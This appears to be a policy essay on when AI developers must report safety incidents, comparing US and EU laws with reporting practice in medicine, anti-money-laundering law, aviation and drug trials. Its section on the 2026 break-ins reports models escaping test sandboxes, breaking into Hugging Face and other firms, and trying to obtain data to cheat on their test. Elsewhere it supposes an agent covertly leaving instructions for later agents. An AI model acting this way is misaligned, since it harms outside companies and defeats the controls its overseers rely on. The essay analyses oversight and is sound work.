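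European law sets different deadlines for different harms. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it complies with the act. As METR summarises the Code, companies have:

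- two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must also send an update at least every four weeks.

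| Law | Status | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk to life |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A "determination", or facts that establish "a reasonable belief" | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk to life |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Reporting duty from 1 January 2027 | Facts that establish "a reasonable belief" | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk to life |
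| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Awareness that the company's model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US, AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill introduced in June 2026 | The developer "knows, or reasonably believes" | 7 days, or less for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm |

### Does the engineer's knowledge count?

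All of these deadlines depend on what the company knows, but the American texts don't explain when a company counts as knowing something. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines sixteen terms for the RAISE Act, and none of them concerns knowledge or belief.

Courts would probably start from the law of agency, the general rules on when one person's acts or knowledge count as another's. Broadly, a company is treated as knowing what an employee learns if it matters to her job. Reading test logs is the engineer's job, so a court could well decide that the company knew when she did. What a receptionist overheard her say about the log at lunch probably would not count as the company's knowledge.

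The facts may also be spread across several people. The engineer might know that the agent tried a password on a server, while a colleague on another team knows that the server's address belongs to a hospital. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about a bank that failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court accepted that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge.

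A company could reply that SB 53 refers to discovering a "critical safety incident", and that an employee who sees an odd log has not discovered one, since she may not know that anyone was hurt or may never have read the statutory list. This is a reasonable reading, and under it the reporting deadline would start to run only when someone qualified had looked at the facts. But the California Legislature directed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings describe timely reporting as essential. The New York and Illinois wording is worse for the company, because learning the facts is enough to start the deadline, even if nobody has drawn the right conclusion from them.

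A cautious company has to plan for the stricter reading. Suppose that in 2027 the agent gets into a hospital's system, a patient is injured, and the log contains enough evidence for a reasonable belief that this happened. The engineer reads the log at six on Friday evening but doesn't mention it until Tuesday's team meeting. If her knowledge counts as the company's, the 72 hours ran out on Monday evening.

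The company can protect itself by telling staff in advance what to pass on, to whom and how quickly. The deadline for staff must be much shorter than the legal one, since someone still has to investigate and write the report. The trigger must also be wider than the legal list, because an engineer reading a log can't see whether someone died or whether the damage reached a billion dollars. A rule such as "Report any connection outside the approved range to the security team within twelve hours" would meet both requirements. A vague word in a statute therefore gives the company a strong reason to write an explicit standard for its staff, even though no law quoted here requires one in those terms.

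The potential fines strengthen this reason. The federal bill would allow fines of up to $2 million per offence and count each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. If an engineer's knowledge started the seven-day clock and the company reported on day 30, it would be 23 days late and could owe up to $46 million. Under SB 53, the maximum fine for failing to report one incident would be $1 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

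The same uncertainty can also give a company a reason to discourage internal reports. If nobody passes the log on, the company's lawyers can argue that it never discovered anything, whereas an internal report creates a dated record of when it knew. The federal bill tries to reduce this temptation by preventing anyone from using a company's report as evidence against it in court. Governments also could not use the report to regulate the company, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to make it easy to report early, while facts are still incomplete. SB 53 has no comparable protection against use in court, although it exempts incident reports from public records requests.

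### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two real companies had incidents similar to those in the invented engineer's log. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several models had escaped from an internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that the company did not intend to release.

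The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that relayed software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then combined further flaws with login credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and took information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its infrastructure.

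On 30 July Anthropic began disclosing similar cases, reporting that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September the total had reached four incidents. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

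As far as the public accounts show, nobody died or was injured in these incidents, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That rules out the three categories in SB 53 that depend on harm. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers autonomous cyberattacks such as these break-ins, but only on a much larger scale.

The deception category fits OpenAI's case better. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and trying to cheat on a test is arguably trying to deceive the people who set it. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a flaw in a server is hacking, not deception. It could add that the test was meant to bring out hacking, although OpenAI surely did not design it to make the models attack its own containment. Even if both answers failed, the state would still have to find a materially increased catastrophic risk. The argument for deception is much weaker in Anthropic's cases, because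 Anthropic's own mistake opened the connection and the company found no concealment.

California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047. He argues that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed it instead of vetoing it.

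The New York and Illinois laws would have had the same result if they had been in force, because they copied California's four categories, and their 72-hour deadline applies only to events on that list. New York's earlier version was broader. According to National Law Review, the text that Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a "safety incident" to include events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as autonomous behaviour by a model. Models breaking out of a test and into another company would probably have qualified. The amendments made the list clearer but removed the kind of incident that happened a few months later.

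In Europe, a break-in at another company seems to count as a "serious cybersecurity breach", which must be reported within five days, though someone would still have to judge whether it was serious. METR also notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The rules may therefore cover GPT-5.6 Sol but not OpenAI's unreleased prototype, although both were involved in the same incident.

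The federal bill would cover these cases most clearly. Its list of reportable activity includes behaviour indicating that a model is attempting to circumvent safeguards or to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". Because an attempt is enough, even the single failed password in the invented engineer's log would count if the server was real.

The bill excludes behaviour in tests only if it comes solely from an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic could try to use this exclusion because they were testing hacking ability. They would have to show that models which attacked real companies in a test would not do something similar after release, which seems difficult.

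The bill also covers near misses. If a model was reasonably likely to cause one of the listed incidents, with a serious risk to national security or public safety, the developer would have to report it unless its own safeguards had stopped the model. In the engineer's case, the server rejected the password, so her employer's safeguards didn't stop the model. She would have to consider what might have happened if the password had worked, so employees and their companies would still need to use judgement despite the bill's longer list.

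### What the companies disclosed

The state's view is that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold, which would make OpenAI's disclosure voluntary under that law. CNA found no general American requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws can apply to particular consequences. For instance, all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, but that duty may fall on the company that the agent broke into.

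OpenAI updated its preliminary account on 18 August, saying it had strengthened containment, extended its monitoring and slowed some training while it checked how well its safeguards worked. CNA reports that outside researchers have since identified further incidents that they allege involve OpenAI-linked agents. If the researchers are right, the public record is incomplete, but that alone would not show whether staff missed those incidents, noticed them and kept quiet, or reported them to managers who published nothing.

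On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face break-in.

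The proposal would require monitoring, which would make it harder for a company to say that it didn't know. But OpenAI did not say in this passage that companies should have to report what they find, or when. It is also unclear whether the passage covers the engineer's log, because a failed password attempt doesn't get past any controls and she would have to decide whether it "could" have.

California may not correct its list soon. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review several definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". The federal bill would let the Secretary of Commerce add new kinds of reportable activity by regulation.

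### No official count yet

Nobody outside the government can yet say how many reports have been made under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

California's first figure will be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that something serious happened but was not on the list (as with Hugging Face), or that employees saw reportable incidents and never passed them on. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state may learn of some incidents from these summaries, but they are confidential too.

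California also hasn't settled how it will sort the incident information it receives. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list this among the design choices the state faces in implementing the law, and argue that the state needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. A broader list would help only if company staff recognise what belongs on it.

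## How well do people judge what they should report?

The best measurements of how people apply a reporting duty that depends on their own judgement come from medicine and banking. Evidence from AI developers consists mostly of interviews and a few anonymous survey answers. The medical studies separate two problems. People disagree about how sure they need to be before reporting, and they fail to recognise events they should report.

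### What doctors mean by "reasonable suspicion"

American states require doctors to report suspected child abuse, and most of their laws use the word "suspicion". Levi and Brown (2005), in *Reasonable suspicion*, tested whether paediatricians agree on what that word means. In spring 2004 they sent an anonymous survey to all 2,051 members of the Pennsylvania chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and 1,249 completed it.

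Levi and Brown asked each doctor to imagine having examined a child whose injury might have come from abuse, with no more information to gather. They then asked how probable abuse would have to be for the doctor to have a reasonable suspicion.

| Probability of abuse needed | Share of paediatricians |
|---|---|
| 10% to 35% | 35% |
| 40% to 50% | 25% |
| 60% to 70% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 15% |

Suppose that staff at an AI developer had the same spread of thresholds, and that they all thought there was a 40% chance that the engineer's unknown server was real. Between 35% and 60% of them would report it. They would agree on the facts and the odds but disagree about what the word requires.

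The doctors also imagined a list of possible explanations for the injury, ordered from most to least likely, and marked how high abuse had to rank. Of the doctors, 12% said it had to be first or second, 41% said third or fourth, and 47% would accept fifth or lower.

For 85% of doctors, the two answers contradicted each other. If abuse ranks fifth, four other explanations are at least as likely. The probabilities of competing explanations can't add up to more than 100%, so abuse can't be more than 20% likely. In general, an explanation in place *k* has a probability of at most 100%/*k*. Yet doctors commonly required a probability of 50% to 60% for a report and also accepted fourth or fifth place.

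That figure probably exaggerates the problem, since many people are bad at putting numbers on their hunches and may still make sensible decisions about a real child. The spread between doctors is harder to explain this way, because it also appears on the ranking scale, which doesn't require anyone to think in percentages.

Experience didn't narrow the spread of answers, so a doctor can evidently know a lot about abuse without knowing how much doubt the law tolerates. Levi and Brown found no remarkable differences by age, expertise in child abuse or how often a doctor reported it. In *Reasonable suspicion: a pilot study of pediatric residents*, 42 trainees gave a range of answers similar to that of experienced physicians. *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting* describes the same exercise at a meeting of the Helfer Society, whose members specialize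 in child abuse and also disagreed widely.

In Relias Media's *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases*, Levi predicts that putting a rough number in the law would lead to "better agreement — not perfect, but better". This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

### How much harm hospital staff report

Levi and Brown measured what doctors thought they would do. Measuring what staff actually report requires an independent record of what they could have reported, which researchers rarely have. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) built one by having reviewers go through the medical records of a national sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The reviewers found 302 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked the hospitals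 whether staff had reported each case, and got answers about 293.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff had reported 40, or 14%, of the cases of patient harm it examined. They had reported only 2 of the 18 most serious cases, which ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported cases included four deaths from bleeding after doses of blood-thinning drugs. All 189 hospitals that responded had a reporting system.

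Hospital administrators explained why staff had not reported the rest. The percentages are shares of all 293 cases, and they don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| What happened | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the harm | 14% |
| Staff did not see it as reportable | 62% |
| – no perceptible error caused it | 12% |
| – it was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| – it did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
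| – it was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| – it happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| – symptoms appeared after discharge | 5% |
| – the patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| – no reason given | 2% |
| Staff usually report this kind of harm, but did not this time | 25% |

These explanations are partly guesses, because administrators were describing their colleagues' thinking from about two years earlier. But they suggest that staff were not hiding harm they recognised as serious. Even if staff had reported everything they usually report, the reporting rate would have risen only to 38%.

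Broad instructions did not solve the problem. The inspectors interviewed administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported at least one case. All of them said they expected staff to report any harm, and even circumstances that could lead to harm, but they conceded that staff might often be unsure what counted as harm. None of the 34 hospitals had a list of events that staff must report, although some of the other hospitals evidently did.

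In the 12% of cases without a perceptible error, staff seem to have equated an incident report with a report of somebody's mistake. The public policies of OpenAI and Anthropic could easily lead employees to confuse incidents with violations in the same way, because those policies put their firmest wording on breaches of rules.

Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 cases of harm connected with catheters, such as infections. A fall is sudden and visible, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection develops over days and each nurse sees only part of it. An agent breaking into a company's server is more like a fall. A model doing slightly worse on safety tests every week is more like an infection, so I expect staff to miss that kind of problem more often.

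HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals gave information on 266 cases of harm. They had missed 49% and captured 35%, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%.

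The fall in missed harm from 86% to 49% compares two different measures. The 2012 figure covers incident reporting systems. The later one counts a case as captured if any of the hospital's monitoring systems picked it up, and hospitals most often found harm through reviews of medical records or real-time patient monitoring. Some of the fall therefore probably came from people and machines checking records, not from staff getting better at deciding what to report.

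The main reason for missing harm had not changed. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed cases to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Reporting was not standard practice at the hospital for 16%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that several hospitals required staff to report only harm that led to serious injury or death.

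Some doctors would say that staff were right to stay silent in many of these cases. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that the inspectors count unavoidable side effects, such as a rash from chemotherapy, as harm. If so, the true rate of under-reporting is lower than 49%. The objection applies less to the deaths in the earlier study. It also illustrates the problem, because staff can't reliably report "harm" while their hospital and its inspectors disagree about what harm is.

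Hospitals also failed to report some cases they had recognized. Of the 94 cases they captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

### Defining suspicion: *R v Da Silva*

A court can define "suspicion" if people disagree about what it means. In 2005 an English jury convicted Hilda Da Silva of helping her husband keep the proceeds of crime. He managed coffee bars at King's Cross station in London, and wages for people who did no work there went into her bank accounts. The prosecution had to prove that she knew or suspected he was engaged in crime, and the trial judge told the jury that "any inkling or fleeting thought" was enough to count as suspicion.

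In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that this went too far. To suspect something, a person must think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion doesn't have to be clear or firmly grounded. The judges refused to require reasonable grounds, because Parliament had used that phrase in a neighbouring section and left it out of this one. They also accepted that someone who suspects, thinks again and honestly dismisses the idea might not count as suspecting. The court still upheld the conviction because the evidence against Da Silva was strong enough.

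The case was about helping a criminal, not about failing to report one. It matters for reporting because the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 uses the same word for the duty of banks and other businesses to report money laundering. (That act separately covers people who have reasonable grounds for suspicion, so a banker who carelessly suspects nothing can still be in breach.)

Under the *Da Silva* test, the engineer must report if she thinks the server is probably fake but could well be real. She has no duty if the log merely makes her uneasy, and probably none if she looks up the address and honestly concludes that it belongs to the simulation. OpenAI sets a similarly low bar for misconduct, which it describes as conduct that "might violate" its policies. Anthropic uses the word "suspected" without defining it, so one employee could read it as the judges in *Da Silva* did and another as something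 close to belief.

The Law Commission (2019), which reviews the law of England and Wales, checked how well reporters applied the test. It analysed 536 reports in which a business sought consent for a transaction, and 100 ordinary reports. Of the reports seeking consent, 15% did not show a suspicion that met even this low standard, and about 53% showed reasonable grounds for suspicion. For the ordinary reports, the figures were 13% and about 32%.

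Official guidance may have made things worse. Guidance for the financial sector said that a suspicion must rest on "some foundation", while guidance for lawyers said that they needed no evidence of money laundering. Guidance for accountants described suspicion in several ways, including "more than mere idle wondering" and "a slight opinion, without sufficient evidence". When the Law Commission asked whether the government should issue one authoritative explanation of suspicion, 28 of 32 respondents agreed.

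A definition therefore helped, but it did not produce a common practice. The figures are limited because some reporters may have had a good suspicion but explained it badly, and because a sample of reports can't include suspicions that nobody reported.

### Taking apart the SEC's double negative

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has rules, in Part 205, for lawyers who represent companies with publicly traded securities. A lawyer who becomes aware of "evidence of a material violation", such as a serious breach of securities law, must report it inside the company. The test for such evidence does not depend on what the lawyer actually believes.

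The SEC's *Final Rule* defines this as credible evidence that makes it "unreasonable, under the circumstances, for a prudent and competent attorney not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. The sentence is easiest to understand from the end:

- "Reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility, but it can mean less than 50%.
- "Unreasonable not to conclude" means that no competent lawyer could sensibly look at the evidence and reach the opposite view.
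- "Credible" excludes gossip, hearsay and innuendo.

Imagine ten competent lawyers with the same evidence. If all ten would conclude that a violation is reasonably likely, a lawyer who concludes otherwise is being unreasonable, and she must report. If six would reach that conclusion and four would have good reasons to doubt it, doubt is reasonable and she has no duty. A simpler rule, "report if it would be reasonable to conclude that a violation is likely", would require a report in both cases. (The head count is only a picture, since the test concerns the quality of the reasons.)

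The double negative thus gives the lawyer the benefit of the doubt when competent people disagree, but the low probability threshold widens her duty to report. She may have to report something she thinks probably did not happen, if every competent lawyer would see a serious chance that it did.

Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented on the SEC's draft wanted a duty to report only when a lawyer actually believed there was a violation. The SEC rejected that trigger and one that required knowledge. But the test it adopted allows for the lawyer's experience, the time available and whether there were colleagues to consult, which should protect a junior lawyer who misses what a specialist would have seen. The SEC explained this when it adopted the rule, so its explanation contains no data on whether lawyers apply the test consistently.

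The SEC's test works best where members of a profession already know what a violation looks like. If an AI developer copied it, the test would work less well for new kinds of model behaviour. Competent researchers often disagree about how to interpret a strange log, and employees would have no duty to report whenever that disagreement was reasonable.

### Why people who notice something stay silent

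A clear definition helps only if the person who notices something tries to apply it. In the 2012 hospital study, a quarter of all cases were of a kind that staff usually reported but did not report this time. The administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had wrongly assumed that a colleague would report the harm.

That assumption can cancel out the advantage of having more witnesses. Suppose that an engineer who reads a log alone would report it 80% of the time, so the company hears nothing in 20% of cases. If three engineers read the log and each still had an 80% chance of reporting, silence would be very rare, at less than 1%. But if each relied on the other two and reported only 30% of the time, nobody would report in 34% of cases. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

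People also get used to problems and stop reporting them. According to the hospital administrators' explanations, staff left about a quarter of all cases unreported for one of three reasons: the harm was an expected side effect, happened often or was typical of the patient. Something similar happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where each odd result that did no visible damage made the next one look normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

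Deference to senior colleagues is harder to measure. The SEC took it seriously enough to limit how far a lawyer can rely on the company's chief legal officer. If the officer simply replies that there is no violation, the lawyer has to consider whether it is reasonable to accept that answer. The SEC reasoned that a company could otherwise end any inquiry without investigating. But nurses made 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 hospital study, so a lower rank does not stop people from reporting routine harm, though it may make them less willing to report a superior's decision.

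Fear of being wrong can keep the engineer silent, because her colleagues will know she raised a false alarm if she reports a fake server, but quite possibly nobody will ever find out if she ignores a real one. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) cites research by Ethan Burris, of the University of Texas at Austin, that identifies two main reasons why employees stay silent: fear, and futility, which means they have learned that speaking up changes nothing.

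The most common explanation for missed harm in the hospital findings was that staff did not think it was harm, which is neither fear nor futility. Training them to be braver would not have led them to report it. Lean Blog argues that the findings point mostly to futility, and some evidence supports this. Of 48 captured cases about which the inspectors had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and improved something after 11.

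### What judgement catches

One large advantage of relying on judgement is that nobody has to foresee the danger. Suppose the engineer finds that after a connection was blocked, her agent left instructions in a shared file, which later agents read and followed. No address outside the approved range appears in the log, and no rule forbids writing to the file. She would report it because it worries her, but a list of reportable events written a year earlier would probably not have included it.

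In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and that the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

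Hospital administrators told HHS OIG that reports from staff directly involved in an event gave more detail and insight about its circumstances and possible causes than other detection methods did. Twelve of the 34 also valued the broad range of events that staff reports could identify.

The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the evidence for the failures. The hospital studies did not count how many reports concerned a danger that no list would have covered. They do show that judgement can work well under better conditions. The reviewers who found the unreported harm were also nurses and doctors using their judgement, but they had the whole medical record, a defined question and time to answer it.

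### Which causes should apply at AI developers?

Employees of AI developers almost certainly have different thresholds for reporting. Paediatricians share medical training and a legal duty to report, yet they could not agree on what suspicion meant. AI developers employ people from many backgrounds, and the field has no settled view of which model behaviours are dangerous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) warns that violations of AI regulations may not be clear-cut, and proposes an advice body that could help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

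Getting used to odd behaviour is probably a greater danger at AI developers than in hospitals. Staff who test models for dangerous abilities try to provoke bad behaviour, so an agent that attacks a server may look like a successful test. Before the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the models had been told that they were in a simulation. An engineer who read those logs would naturally have assumed the same. She might also assume that monitoring software had already flagged anything serious, just as the hospital staff assumed that a colleague had already reported the problem.

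The direct evidence is mainly about fear and ignorance of the rules. AIWI found in interviews that many insiders did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and it notes that employees in other industries are often unaware of reporting channels too. The interviews also suggest that some insiders distrust the system, suspecting that a report would be ineffective or even a trap that would make their working lives harder. At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn that an employee had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If so, even learning the rules could feel risky.

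*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. This matters particularly at OpenAI, which prefers staff to raise safety concerns in normal meetings before escalating them. But "AI workers" is a broad term, and the finding may not apply to the few companies that build the most capable models.

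Dismissals can add to the fear whatever their real cause. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her concerns were unrelated to the dismissal and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining employees take this as a warning. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites later dismissals at OpenAI as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. Koch works with AIWI, so these accounts and AIWI's interviews are not independent of each other.

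Better data may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI has opened to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies, so the results won't show whether staff understand OpenAI's wording better than Anthropic's.

A developer could answer part of this question by repeating Levi and Brown's experiment with its own staff. It would show a hundred employees the engineer's log and ask each how likely it would have to be that the server was real before they reported it. If the answers ranged from 10% to 75%, as the paediatricians' did, the company would know that its staff were applying many different thresholds to the same word.

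## What happens when a written standard decides what is reported?

Written standards in aviation and drug safety decide in advance much of what staff must report. European airlines work from long lists of reportable events, and drug companies check whether an account of a side effect includes four basic facts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has figures on what happened when it asked drug companies to use more judgement. None of this evidence comes from AI developers.

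### Aviation: named people, listed events and a deadline

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) lists the people who must report. They include aircraft captains, air traffic controllers, people who design, build or maintain aircraft, and ground staff who fuel, load, de-ice or tow them.

Suppose a captain abandons a take-off because a warning light comes on. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists "any rejected take-off" among the events that must be reported. The captain therefore has 72 hours to report it to the airline, even if nobody was in danger and stopping was the right decision.

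Designated staff at the airline then assess the report independently and keep the captain's identity confidential. The airline has 72 hours from learning of the event to pass the details to an aviation authority. It also classifies the risk, and the authority reviews that classification. If the airline finds an actual or potential danger, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days of the captain's report and, in principle, final results within three months. It must also tell its staff what it does in response to reports.

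The captain only has to recognise a rejected take-off. Other people decide how serious it was, after the report has arrived.

Not every entry is so simple. The 2015 list for aircraft operations has 73 entries, and nine of them apply only if the event "has or could have endangered" the aircraft or a person. A pilot who misreads the autopilot's mode has to decide whether that mistake could have been dangerous. Another entry covers any human performance that "could have contributed to" an accident, which is broad enough to include most mistakes. (Dutch rules on unusual bank transactions also mix fixed indicators with ones that need judgement.)

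One entry for maintenance staff makes incorrect assembly of a part reportable if someone finds it during an inspection that was not intended to look for it. A planned check is supposed to catch such faults, so finding one by luck may mean that the check failed. An AI developer could similarly require a report when an agent attacks a server during an ordinary coding task, but treat an attack on a fake server in a hacking test as a test result.

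Every airline must also run a voluntary reporting system for events that are not on the lists and for anything a person perceives as a hazard. People without a duty to report can use it too. Whether a report is mandatory or voluntary, an employer may not penalise staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

The two regulations describe how the system works but give no figures on how well it works. Countries must publish a yearly review of aggregated information on reports, but a count of reports can't show how many listed events people did not report. Measuring that requires an independent record, such as the medical files in the American hospital studies.

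### Drug safety: four facts and no verdict on the cause

Once a drug is on sale, companies follow an international standard, which the European Medicines Agency published in its latest version as EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). A case qualifies for a report to a regulator only if it has at least:

- one adverse event, or another relevant observation such as an overdose
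- one suspect drug
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable person who supplied the information

Suppose a doctor phones a drug company to say that a patient fainted after taking its tablets, but she doesn't know whether the tablets were responsible. Because she volunteered the information, it counts as a suspected reaction even though nobody has stated a cause. The employee who takes the call doesn't have to judge the cause. If one of the four facts is missing, the company has to try to get it.

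Regional rules then determine which cases the company must send to the regulator, usually based on whether the event was serious and whether the drug's label already mentions it. An expedited report must arrive within 15 days. If the company can't tell whether the label covers the event, it should treat the event as unexpected and report it.

This approach is suitable when one case proves very little and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. A single fainting fit could have many causes, but two hundred might reveal a pattern. The four facts don't guarantee that the regulator hears about every reaction, because a doctor or patient has to mention it first.

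If an AI developer had a similar rule, the engineer with the strange log would report which model was running, what it did, which system it tried to enter and who saw the log, without having to decide whether the server was real.

### Why the FDA asked for more judgement in clinical trials

Clinical trials are different because many of the patients are already ill and their doctors record every bad thing that happens to them. The company running a trial (the sponsor) must send the FDA an expedited report if an event is serious, unexpected and suspected to result from the drug. An event is "unexpected" if the brochure for the trial's doctors doesn't list it as a known risk of that particular drug.

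American rules already required a "reasonable possibility" that the drug had caused the event. In practice, sponsors often reported serious events that the patient's disease could explain, even when they had little reason to think the drug was the cause.

In 2003 the FDA proposed a definition that would have made this near-automatic reporting official. A "reasonable possibility" would have meant that a connection "cannot be ruled out". The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) reports that nearly all the comments opposed this definition. Critics pointed out that nobody can completely rule out a connection, so sponsors would have to report almost every serious, unexpected event. The extra reports would make real warnings harder to find and might make the trial's doctors less vigilant.

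The proposal could also have damaged the trials. In many trials, neither doctors nor patients know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, because that knowledge could bias the results. The proposal would have required sponsors to reveal which treatment a patient was taking in nearly every serious, unexpected case. Three comments supported the proposal as a cautious approach.

The FDA sided with the critics. Its final rule, which took effect in March 2011, defines a reasonable possibility as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship" between the drug and the event. The FDA stressed that the legal criteria had not changed and that applying them "will always require judgment". It used the new text mainly to tell sponsors to stop reporting more than the criteria required.

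It also gave examples of evidence that would be enough:

- a single case of something rare that drugs are known to cause, such as a severe liver injury
- one or more cases of something otherwise uncommon among the patients, such as a torn tendon
- a comparison showing that a common event happens more often among patients who take the drug

Suppose 1,000 elderly patients in a trial take an osteoporosis drug and 1,000 take a placebo. If 20 people in the drug group and 19 in the placebo group have heart attacks, the drug is probably harmless to the heart, but a standard of "cannot be ruled out" would still require 20 reports. If the numbers are 40 and 19, the drug may well be dangerous, but nobody could tell from a single report without counting the cases in both groups.

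### Why the reports kept coming

The FDA expected the number of reports to fall by about 90%, according to the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2015), which promotes better ways of running trials. The number did not fall. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016) found that the FDA's office for cancer and blood diseases received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and that the number per drug application rose slightly after the new rule.

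The researchers, who worked at the FDA, also audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and found 22 of them (14%) informative. Given the sample size, the true share was probably no higher than about 20%.

Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, writes that only 38 of the 160 reports in the audit met all three criteria, and 16 of those concerned events that the sponsor could have anticipated in such patients anyway. Of all 160 reports, 54% described events that the brochure already listed as known risks.

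That last figure is surprising, because checking a brochure takes much less judgement than deciding what caused a heart attack. Sponsors were sending reports that failed one of the clearest parts of the standard, so the difficulty of judging causes can't explain all the over-reporting.

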